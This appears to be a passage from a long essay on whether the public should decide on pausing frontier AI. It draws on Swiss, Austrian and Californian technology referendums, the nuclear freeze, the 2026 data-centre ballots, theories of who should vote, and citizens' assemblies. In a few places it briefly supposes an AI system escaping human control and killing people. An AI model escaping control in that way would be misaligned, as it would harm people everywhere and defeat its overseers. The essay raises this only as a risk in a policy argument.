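Congress has acted when a harm had identifiable victims. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2 after teenage victims and their parents campaigned for it. A bereaved parent also supported California's law on companion chatbots, which followed that October. Large technology companies could accept the federal law because it cost them little, but a halt to frontier training would cost them much more.

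Public pressure has had the least effect on whether to slow AI development, the question that matters most to PauseAI. Trump has resisted slowing it because he thinks China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, and even among Republicans a majority thought development was too fast. He can ignore these views fairly safely while so few people rank AI as their top issue. The government has taken smaller steps. In October 2026, its Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting, ordered a report on AI risks that covers control of the models, and began setting up a system for reporting incidents.

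A pause treaty would need far more than the 2025 coalition could deliver, because a president would have to negotiate it and 67 senators would have to approve it. The senators who voted to let states regulate AI were not voting to stop its development, and most of them have never had to take a position on stopping it.

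## When voters decided whether a technology should go ahead

Politicians can ignore a poll or a march, but not a binding referendum. In Switzerland, Austria and California, voters have had the chance to stop nuclear power or genetically modified crops whatever their governments wanted. The results depended heavily on the exact proposal, and some of the bans long outlasted the public mood that produced them.

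### A ten-year pause in Switzerland

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a change to the constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, opponents of nuclear power used this right twice, and both proposals went to voters on 23 September 1990. One would have phased out the country's nuclear plants, and the other barred the authorities from licensing new ones for ten years. "New" meant any plant that had no federal building permit by 30 September 1986 (Menzi 2010, *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg*). The government and both houses of parliament opposed the ten-year ban.

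Voters accepted the ten-year halt by 946,077 votes to 789,209 and, on the same day, rejected the phase-out by 915,739 to 816,289, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (1991). The halt got about 130,000 more yes votes than the phase-out. In a survey afterwards, supporters of the halt mentioned the risks of nuclear power, but also a wish for ten years to think and explore other energy sources. The campaign had reassured them that Switzerland could return to nuclear power if it ran short of electricity.

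The halt became part of the constitution, and nobody built a new plant in the 1990s. The halt was probably only part of the reason, because the developers of Kaiseraugst, the campaigners' original target, had already given up. The existing reactors kept running, and the government let the operators of Mühleberg and Leibstadt increase their output. Similarly, a ban on new AI models would not stop a lab from improving an old one.

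Voters later changed their minds more than once. In May 2003, almost 60% refused to extend the halt and two-thirds rejected a proposal to close all the plants by 2014, according to Swissinfo's *Voters throw out nuclear ban*. In 2017, six years after the Fukushima accident, just over 58% backed an energy law that banned new reactors, according to MIT Technology Review's *Switzerland Votes to Phase Out Nuclear Power*. Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift that ban, a plan Euronews (2026) called divisive. Voters will make the final decision on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*.

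This record is fairly encouraging for people who think the public should decide. It is less so for people who think a single mistake with superintelligence would be permanent, because voters who can impose a halt can also lift it once memories of the last accident fade.

### Five years without modified crops, then twenty-five

The Swiss halt on genetically modified crops has lasted much longer. On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters, with a majority in every canton, approved a five-year ban on growing such crops commercially. The government and parliament had again recommended a no vote. The ban applied only to farming, so scientists could still run field trials and companies could import approved modified food and animal feed. Few Swiss farmers wanted to grow these crops anyway, and many supported the ban because it helped them sell their produce as natural.

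The government used the pause to fund research. In 2012, researchers in a national programme of about 30 projects reported that they had found no evidence that modified crops harmed health or the environment. They also expected the crops to bring Swiss farmers little profit. Parliament kept the ban and has since extended it several times, most recently to the end of 2030.

The Swiss ban is a good precedent for critics who suspect that a temporary pause on AI would never end. It continued even after the Swiss researchers gave a fairly reassuring answer about safety. Politicians had little reason to end it, because hardly anyone was losing money. An AI pause would cost companies far more, so they would press much harder to have it lifted.

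### Austria's finished reactor

Austria had already built its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when it held a referendum on whether to switch the plant on. Voters decided whether a parliamentary resolution of July 1978 on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which covered the opening of Zwentendorf, should become law. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes on a turnout of 64.1%. Polls had predicted a clear yes, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*.

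Legally, the vote only blocked the law that would have opened Zwentendorf, but in December parliament unanimously banned nuclear power stations throughout the country. The plant never ran, and it had cost its owners 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion) by the time they gave up on it.

Austria is a particularly useful case for people who distrust negotiating with industry, because its government, trade unions and employers' associations settled major economic questions among themselves. All three wanted the nuclear plant and had negotiated an agreement on it, but voters overruled them in a referendum. Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, describes the result as a defeat for all three.

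Bayer is more sceptical that the public or the anti-nuclear movement deserves the credit, and thinks the position of the main opposition party, the ÖVP, decided the outcome. The ÖVP had long supported nuclear power, but it declined to ask its voters to vote yes, and many of them stayed at home. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost. The House of Austrian History, a museum in Vienna, says this made ÖVP members particularly active against the plant. Some people were therefore voting on Kreisky. The ÖVP's position may well have decided the outcome, but only 30,000 votes separated the sides, so the movement's years of organising could easily have decided it too.

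The argument over Zwentendorf continued for most of the following decade. Public opinion moved back towards opening the plant, and in 1980 the unions led a fairly successful petition for it, while a rival petition against nuclear power disappointed its organisers. In March 1985 Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, tried and failed to arrange a second referendum. The Chernobyl accident ended the debate a year later.

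The ban survived those years because both big parties had accepted that only another referendum could reverse the result. Political bias towards the status quo makes a pause hard to win, but it helped the movement keep the ban once it had won.

### California's Proposition 15

California's anti-nuclear campaigners lost by a wide margin but still got much of what they wanted. Proposition 15, on the ballot on 8 June 1976, set two conditions for nuclear power. The $560 million federal cap on the industry's liability for an accident had to be lifted, and two-thirds of the state legislature had to find that safety systems and waste disposal worked. If the conditions weren't met, the state would allow no new plants, and existing ones would have to cut their output to 60% of capacity and later by another 10% a year. About two-thirds of voters rejected the proposition, and voters in six other states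 rejected similar proposals that November.

Supporters and opponents of California's nuclear initiative disagreed about who was competent to judge nuclear safety. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976), supporters argued that when experts disagree so sharply, the public should decide. Opponents replied that neither the public nor its elected representatives could understand nuclear safety. Supporters also asked why an industry so sure that accidents wouldn't happen needed a limit on its liability for them, and someone could ask an AI company the same question.

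Utilities and manufacturers had $7 million to spend against the proposition, and its supporters had $1 million. This gap may not have changed the result. RAND's *Evaluating nuclear power* found that two-thirds of the public supported further nuclear development and voted accordingly.

Six days before the vote, California's legislature had passed three milder laws. One barred new plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Environmental Law Reporter suggested that the laws might have persuaded undecided voters that Proposition 15 was premature. The federal government still has no permanent disposal site, so the restriction remains in force fifty years later. The utility PG&E challenged it up to the Supreme Court and lost in 1983. In April 2026 a state assembly committee blocked a bill to exempt small reactors, according to *Happy Birthday,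 Nuclear Safeguards Act* (Christie, 2026), written for the Sierra Club, which opposes changing the law.

Legislators seem to have passed the laws at least partly to prevent something stricter, so a ballot measure can be useful even when it loses. But the laws didn't shrink nuclear power in the next decade. They exempted plants already well under construction, and the large Diablo Canyon plant opened in 1985. Utilities across the country were abandoning nuclear projects because of the cost, so California might have built few new reactors even without the laws.

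### Asilomar and the residents of Cambridge

In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten American colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different sources. They worried, for instance, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued binding rules for the laboratories it funded.

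The Asilomar pause is probably the best example of insiders agreeing to stop, without fines or inspectors. But it lasted only about seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments, and two of its biologists, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the university for years over other matters, held crowded public hearings. In July 1976 the city council called for a three-month halt to experiments that required either of the two highest of four containment levels, and later extended it for another three months. Harvard and MIT complied.

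The city manager then appointed a panel of residents, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a heating-oil dealer, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. They met for about four months and questioned scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal rules, with some additions, such as a city biohazards committee. The council wrote these recommendations into law in February and kept a ban on experiments at the highest level of containment.

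The Cambridge panel only advised, and residents never voted on the question, so the case is closer to the citizens' assemblies some people propose for AI than to a referendum. It is good evidence that ordinary people can handle a technical subject. It also shows that a halt need not drive an industry away. Companies evidently preferred clear rules to an open-ended dispute with residents. The city extended its rules to private companies in 1981, Biogen moved in soon afterwards, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

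The feared accidents didn't happen, and the federal government began relaxing its rules in 1978. People who think the fear of AI is exaggerated can cite this, while people who want a pause can answer that caution delayed Cambridge's scientists by only about seven months. The residents had an easier task than an AI panel would, because scientists had already worked out levels of containment that the city could adopt and tighten. People who study AI have no agreed equivalent for a superintelligent system.

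### The nuclear freeze

Of these campaigns, the nuclear freeze was the most like a treaty-based pause. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on compliance. In March 1982, 161 Vermont towns backed the idea at town meetings. That autumn it was on the ballot in ten states. Nine approved it and Arizona rejected it. About 60% of all the votes were in favour, though California approved it by only 52% to 48%.

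None of these votes bound either superpower. California's measure required the governor to write to the president, urging him to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union. States had no power over nuclear weapons, so their voters could demand little more than such a letter.

In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a watered-down freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it voted to fund a new nuclear missile, the MX. Members of Congress could vote for the freeze to please campaigners and still please the Pentagon by funding the missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. The political scientist David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians had taken over the movement's language and weakened its demand.

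Relations between the superpowers got worse after the New York march of June 1982, which Irreplaceable treats as a turning point. In November 1983 the United States began deploying new medium-range missiles in Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. A year later Ronald Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a nuclear freeze.

The two governments eventually agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles in 1987 and to cut their long-range weapons in 1991. Historians who credit the movement mostly say that it pushed Reagan towards negotiating. Lawrence Wittner makes the fullest case in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003). He cites Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, who recalled that the White House saw the freeze as a threat to its support in Congress and possibly to Reagan's re-election. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International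 Cooperation* (1998), also concluded that public pressure helped to bring the administration into talks. Reagan proposed talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, when the freeze was spreading quickly, but the march can't have caused the proposal because it took place a month later.

Other historians emphasise causes that had little to do with marchers:

- Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), attributes Reagan's change of tone to the autumn of 1983, when he learned that a NATO exercise might have made Soviet leaders fear a real attack.
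- Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had wanted to get rid of these weapons long before the movement existed.
- Nearly everyone gives a large role to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on the military.
- Some conservatives say that the missiles the protesters tried to stop gave Moscow a reason to bargain.

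In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista found that Western scientists in private contact with Soviet colleagues also influenced Soviet policy, including Gorbachev's decision to suspend nuclear tests. This gives some support to people who favour quiet diplomacy.

The movement probably helped to start talks by making it politically harder for Reagan to refuse to negotiate. It never got a freeze, and the treaties came only after a change of Soviet leader, which American voters had no say in. Today's campaigners can reasonably cite 1982 as evidence that a large movement can bring a reluctant president to negotiate, but not that one huge march leads to a treaty.

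### Data centres on the ballot in 2026

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, the buildings full of chips on which companies train and run AI models. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted 41 measures in 10 states. The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states but describes much the same outcome.

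The measures varied a lot in strength. Among Ohio's 21 measures, those in Granville and Urbana banned data centres outright, while those in Sunbury and Defiance banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A community in Wisconsin will now require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory, so officials can ignore the results.

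*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures came from citizens rather than officials, and that 77% of voters opposed the data centres. The movement against AI development would like majorities this large, but people were voting mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Someone in Granville who doesn't want a data centre next door may have no opinion about superintelligence, and may use ChatGPT every day. Campaigners who present these results as a mandate for a pause would be overstating what people voted for.

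### What a town can stop

A local ban on data centres is easy to enforce, because nobody can hide a building that uses as much electricity as a small city. It may also be safer in court than a law about AI itself. The Supreme Court upheld California's nuclear law in 1983 because it accepted that the state was protecting residents from the cost of plants with nowhere to put their waste. A law based on radiation safety, which was a federal matter, would probably have failed. Local governments have long decided what people may build, so a town that bans data centres over noise and water use is using an established power. A state that banned frontier training as too dangerous would invite the kind of lawsuit that Trump has told the Justice Department to bring.

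Campaigners therefore face an awkward choice, because the measures most likely to survive a lawsuit are the least related to what AI can do. A company that loses a vote in one Ohio town can build in another state or abroad. It can also put better chips into its existing data centres, much as the Swiss operators got more power out of old reactors. Ohio alone has more than 200 data centres in operation. Researchers also keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute, and planning rules cannot prevent this.

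State-wide bans would have more effect. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on building data centres, and Ruddock reports that Texas's governor-elect has called for one until the legislature can pass restrictions. If several large states did this, compute would become scarcer and more expensive, and AI development would probably slow somewhat. But any slowdown would affect careful and careless labs alike, and hospitals and video services that rent space in data centres would also pay more. The labs that already own the most chips might gain an advantage over new competitors. A construction ban would also not end when a lab showed that it could control its models, because the ban would not depend on that.

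The United States has no national referendum, so Americans can't vote directly on whether a lab may train a more powerful model. Swiss voters could ban such training in Switzerland, but the leading labs train their models elsewhere, and anyone with an internet connection can use those models. Austria had a similar problem with nuclear power. Its voters kept their own reactor switched off, but fallout from Chernobyl reached them in 1986.

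## Who should have a vote on AI, and on what question?

People who want the public to decide about AI often appeal to "one person, one vote", but that rule doesn't specify which people should vote together. In 2024, about 245 million Americans (roughly 3% of humanity) were eligible to vote, and about 155 million (less than 2%) did. An American president could agree to a pause in AI development, or refuse one, without the other 97% of humanity having had a vote.

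Counting staff at frontier labs equally with everyone else, as the LessWrong commenter wanted, would give them almost no power as voters. If the leading labs employ 25,000 people, which is a rough guess, that is about one for every 10,000 eligible American voters, or three in every million people in the world. Many of them are foreign citizens who can't vote in American elections. Lab staff get their influence from what they know, what they build and what their employers can spend.

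### Everyone affected, or everyone the law binds

Political philosophers have two main answers to who should vote. One is the all-affected principle, under which everyone a decision affects should have a right to take part in making it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) limits this right to competent adults whose interests the decision is likely to affect significantly.

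The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle leads to a nearly global electorate. His argument, as Lagerspetz presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. Whom a decision affects often depends on what the voters choose. If a town can either build a road or do nothing, one choice may change life for some residents and the other choice for different residents.
2. Nobody can therefore list the affected people before the vote, so everyone whom any of the options might affect should take part.
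3. Money or time spent on one thing could have gone to almost anything else, so almost any decision might affect almost anyone.

Goodin concluded that, ideally, nearly everyone on Earth would have a vote on nearly every decision, whichever country was making it, though he knew this was impractical. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he later proposed a higher tier of government that would deal only with matters that cross borders, while towns and countries kept control of their own affairs.

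Lagerspetz objects that people wanted to use the principle to decide where one electorate should end and another begin, but Goodin's version has no boundaries. Lagerspetz also thinks extra voters can do harm. If a decision affects a thousand people and a million others may vote on it, the million could decide it out of prejudice. Goodin had assumed that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out.

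This is a serious objection to letting a whole country decide whether a small town gets a data centre. It hardly applies to superintelligence, which would affect everyone. A system that escaped control could kill people in every country, and one that worked as intended would transform every country's economy. A halt would also affect people everywhere, by delaying any cures superintelligence might have found. The all-affected principle therefore supports a global vote on superintelligence even without Goodin's third step.

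Under the rival all-subjected principle, everyone bound by a government's laws should have a say in making them. Lagerspetz credits this idea, more than the all-affected principle, with the historical spread of the vote. During the French Revolution, Olympe de Gouges argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

The all-subjected principle produces a much smaller electorate for AI. An American law on frontier training would bind people in America, so Americans would vote on it. A Kenyan would have no vote, although a system trained in Texas might kill her. A lab's decision to train a model isn't a law, so the principle gives outsiders no say in it until a government intervenes. A treaty would widen the electorate, because each member state would bind its own citizens. Laws that apply abroad would also widen it, and Goodin points out that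 many states already claim the right to prosecute foreigners overseas for counterfeiting or terrorism.

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate the problem with a novel in which a billionaire uses a gun in Texas to fire sulphur into the atmosphere and cool the planet. Some countries gain and others get worse storms. They ask whether people in the countries that lose should have any say if Americans benefit and approve. It would be strange to deny them a say just because the gun is in Texas, and just as strange to deny people a say on AI because the data centre is in another country. But nobody can hold a binding world vote. A treaty between governments is the nearest available substitute, though a poor one for people who can't vote their governments out.

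### Consent to a grave risk

Campaigners also argue that nobody may impose a grave risk on other people without their consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two family members. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström observes that the driver at least asked, while Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people his company may be putting at risk.

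The standard difficulty is that nearly everything people do imposes some risk on others. If I have an absolute right not to be put at risk, you can't drive through my town without my permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requiring everyone's actual consent would let citizens block one another until society came to a standstill. Philosophers have proposed several solutions.

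One option is to allow risks below some threshold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wouldn't halt AI development over a chance of extinction below 2%, partly because AI might save people from other disasters. Häggström declines to name a figure, but calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A usable threshold would also have to cover the whole AI race. Häggström warns against applying a limit separately to each new model, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

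Another approach is to allow the risk but require whoever imposes it to pay compensation. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with this even for ordinary risks. After human extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

A more promising answer is reciprocity. You may drive near me because I may drive near you, and we both gain from living in a society with cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the view that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Frontier AI doesn't fit this view well, because ordinary people don't expose AI engineers to any comparable danger. A defender of the labs can answer that more than a billion people already use AI and that better models may cure diseases. But the people exposed to the risk should have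 some way to say whether they accept it in return for those benefits.

Häggström accepts that requiring individual consent won't work, because it gives every person a veto over any large project. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is central and voters are well informed. In August 2025 he thought neither condition held. Collective consent is weaker than the consent the taxi passengers gave, because the outvoted minority is still exposed to the risk, but it is far more than the companies have obtained.

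### Objections to letting the public decide

The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that most voters know little about politics and that many think about it like sports fans. He believes people have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury, and has suggested giving more votes to people who pass a test of knowledge. His view seems to fit AI well, since few voters could explain what happens in a training run.

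But many of the people who know most about frontier models are paid to build them, and they disagree sharply about the danger. Part of the decision is also a value judgment. An engineer may know better than a nurse how likely a model is to escape control, but not how much risk of death is worth accepting for the chance of a cure.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, argues that diverse groups who deliberate together make better decisions than individual experts, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains. This is a good reason to hold a citizens' assembly but a weaker one to hold a referendum, where most people vote after little or no deliberation. Thomas Christiano instead defends democracy on the ground that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. A council of AI experts would not meet that requirement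 even if it decided wisely.

Equal votes may also seem unfair to people with more at stake. A lab employee could lose a job and a fortune in shares, and a patient with an incurable disease could lose the hope of a treatment. If having an interest entitles someone to a vote, Lagerspetz sees no obvious reason why a bigger interest shouldn't entitle them to more. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss several ways of weighting votes. One makes a person's vote on each decision proportional to how much it affects them. Another gives everybody the same total voting power to divide among decisions. The second would help a small, committed movement on an issue that most voters consider a low priority, but it would also help lab staff.

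Goodin defends equal votes by arguing that representatives deal with many issues, and people with more at stake in one usually have less at stake in another. He admits that this doesn't work for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, and it doesn't work for a referendum on AI either, which also decides a single issue. But weighting votes by stake would require somebody to measure everyone's stakes, and people would exaggerate theirs. An engineer and a nurse also have the same stake in whether AI kills everyone. Weighting would change little here anyway. If each of 25,000 lab employees had a hundred votes, they would cast 2.5 million votes, about 1% of the American total.

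Future people have a great deal at stake in AI but can't vote on it. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth, which would make today's population less than a millionth of everyone with a stake. Lagerspetz thinks the all-affected principle doesn't cover future people, because they can't take part in politics or authorise anyone to represent them, but that a spokesman for their interests might improve decisions. Living voters can also protect them by being especially cautious about anything a later generation couldn't undo. That favours a pause over risking extinction, although future people could also lose something if the pause lasted many decades.

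Companies have rights under existing law. They own their chips and models, and the American constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A government that imposed a pause would have to follow proper procedures and might conceivably owe compensation. But legislatures often restrict dangerous businesses without compensating them. Goodin agrees that majorities must stay out of people's private lives, and takes no position on whether associations deserve similar protection. Even if they do, it is hard to call a project private when it could kill people on other continents.

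The most direct attack on public control comes from Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI*. He opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment, for five reasons:

- the demand has weak grounds, because legitimacy doesn't require it
- it duplicates existing forms of government
- participation uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice
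- it is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own
- it is the wrong response to the injustices that its supporters care about

He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight plausible-sounding objections to democratising AI are misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

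Himmelreich's objections are persuasive for routine decisions. Holding a public meeting about every chatbot setting is unnecessary, and the people with time to attend wouldn't be typical. His objections are weaker for a single decision about whether to build something that might kill everyone. Existing institutions could make that decision, but so far none has stopped the race to build it. His alternative is also compatible with much of what the mobilisers want. An elected legislature could ban superintelligence and create an accountable agency to enforce the ban, with very little of the participation he criticises.

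### Referendums, legislatures and assemblies

The public can decide through a referendum, elected legislators, or a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery study a question and make recommendations.

| | Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Referendum** | Everyone who votes | The result has clear public authority | Most voters have little time to study a complicated yes-or-no question |
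| **Legislature** | Elected representatives | It can amend a law as AI changes | Companies lobby it, and AI is one issue among dozens |
| **Citizens' assembly** | Usually between 40 and a few hundred people | Members have time to learn and don't need donors | Nobody elected them, and governments can ignore them |

To select an assembly's members, organisers typically send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households. Most people don't reply. Organisers then hold a second lottery among the volunteers to form a group that matches the population by age, sex, region and education, and sometimes by opinion on the subject. Members usually get expenses and some payment. Over several weekends they hear experts and campaigners from different sides, discuss the evidence in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations.

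People willing to give up several weekends to discuss AI may differ from their neighbours in ways no organiser thought to measure, and the second lottery can't correct for those differences. Whoever chooses the experts also has a lot of influence, which is a good reason to keep AI companies from paying for the event.

Assemblies seem to work best when another body makes the final decision. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. France's 150-member climate convention was less successful. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a campaign document from One Project, wrongly calls the convention's recommendations binding.

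One Project still divides the work sensibly. Assemblies would set goals and settle disputed trade-offs, and expert panels would evaluate risks and work out the details. Referendums would ratify the assemblies' proposals, so AI policy wouldn't go straight to a popular vote. One Project also proposes a permanent Global AI Assembly, modelled on the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, with a technical body to turn citizens' decisions into standards.

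### Landemore's proposal for AI

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes consulting the whole world in three stages. First, AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This would produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. Participants would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, countries would hold their own assemblies, and referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft.

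The constitution wouldn't bind anyone the way a treaty does. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts can't enforce but governments and campaigners cite against offenders.

Landemore's first stage would depend on OpenAI, Google and Meta, because only they can reach so many people quickly. She admits that participants might not represent humanity and that the chatbots wouldn't be neutral. The Economist compared 25 AI models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. Some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. Landemore hopes the later stages would correct for this, but by then the companies running the first stage would already have influenced what everyone else discusses.

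Landemore's next essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), is closer to what campaigners for a pause want. It calls for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier labs and national governments. She thinks such an assembly could slow development in a way that slogans can't. Its independence would make its verdict more credible, but governments would have to act on it.

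Experiments so far have been much more modest. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. According to Landemore, this model's answers were less biased in some areas than the standard model's. Anthropic still used a small internal team and a few outside experts to write Claude's new constitution in January 2026. OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company could have supported. Meta held online discussions about generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries.

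Universities have run smaller events. Forty people took part in a Swiss assembly in November 2025 and made 20 proposals (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The center's *AI, good servant, bad master* describes heavy use of AI alongside serious worries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. In Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day event in spring 2026, and the resulting report called for a full citizens' assembly on AI (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

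These experiments show that ordinary people can produce usable advice about how AI should behave, though none had the power to stop a lab. They are weak evidence of what an assembly would decide about a pause, because they mostly dealt with how companies and governments should use AI.

### Who writes the question

The wording of the question could matter as much as who votes on it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the same ban easily beat having no regulation but lost badly to compulsory safeguards. Swiss voters accepted a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants on the same day they refused to close the existing ones. Whoever writes the question can therefore strongly influence the result, and a citizens' assembly would be well suited to writing it.

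One possible answer comes from a public statement from late 2025, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its signatories want a ban on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". This sensibly leaves the technical question to scientists and gives the public a separate say, but it doesn't specify which public or how strong the support must be. A fair ballot would also mention the drawbacks. The same paper acknowledges that its proposed treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead and hurt financial markets.

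The ballot also needs a default. Under present law, companies may train larger models until somebody forbids it, but if consent comes first, they should wait until somebody authorises it. The two rules give opposite results when voters are evenly split, stay at home or never get a vote. Because politics strongly favours the status quo, campaigners might gain more by changing the default than by winning any single vote.

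### If the public votes to continue

If most voters choose, after a fair campaign, to let frontier training continue, anyone who argued that the public should decide can't then dismiss the result. A campaigner who would accept only a vote for a pause wants the pause itself and sees voting as a way to get it. Opposing what you believe is a deadly mistake isn't shameful, whatever the majority thinks, but it's a different position from "let the public decide". A movement should know which position it holds before the vote.

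A vote to continue AI development might satisfy PauseAI's demand for democratic control but not its demand for safety, because public approval wouldn't reduce the danger. PauseAI could therefore keep asking for a pause without contradicting itself. The losing side in a democracy usually obeys the law, keeps arguing and asks for another vote, as opponents of nuclear power did in Switzerland.

If a majority votes to build superintelligence, there might not be another vote. Many people who think a majority may decide almost anything still deny that it may abolish future elections, and a project that kills the voters would end elections too. An American majority also can't consent on behalf of the rest of humanity. Both are good arguments against counting such a vote, but people who think the risk is tiny will reject the first, and the losing side can always find some reason why a vote shouldn't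 count.

Campaigners should therefore raise these points while the rules are still open. They could ask for permission that expires after two years, for a two-thirds majority, or for a new vote whenever outside evaluators report a specified danger. If they lose under rules they accepted, they should treat the result as legitimate and try to change people's minds. A small group that turned to sabotage would be imposing its judgement on everybody else, as it accuses the labs of doing.

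If the public votes to let AI development continue, campaigners who want to bargain with companies could still ask Anthropic to stop frontier training, just as health campaigners ask shops not to sell cigarettes, because the vote permits training but doesn't require it. A joint halt by every major lab is harder to defend, because campaigners and executives would then be overruling the voters, and without their knowledge if the halt were secret. If the public instead votes for a full stop, a movement that has already promised a company its support for a mild slowdown will have to break its promise or side against the voters.

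### A hearing or a veto

AI companies have a good claim to be heard. They know things about their models that legislators need to know, and a pause would bind them more directly than anyone else. A fair process would give them notice of a proposed law, a chance to submit evidence and answer criticism, and access to a court if officials exceeded their powers. Fung and Gray point out that people can influence a decision in ways other than voting, such as speaking at a public meeting.

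None of this entitles a company to a veto. A company has a veto if the decision cannot go ahead when it objects. The chemical manufacturers who advised on the weapons treaty had only a hearing, because governments could have signed without them. A company can also acquire a veto that nobody meant to give it by threatening to move abroad, withholding information that only it has, or meeting ministers so often that nobody else gets their attention.

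Eligible lab employees can vote as citizens, and an assembly or legislature can call their employers as witnesses. The hearings should be public so voters can judge the companies' evidence.

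## How a treaty-based pause would be enforced, and what part companies would play

Governments could sign a treaty to pause AI without asking any company, but to enforce it, their inspectors would have to work in company buildings and check machines that the companies' engineers understand best. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out in detail how this might work and includes a draft treaty of fifteen articles. They describe many of its numbers as best guesses and expect governments to negotiate their own text.

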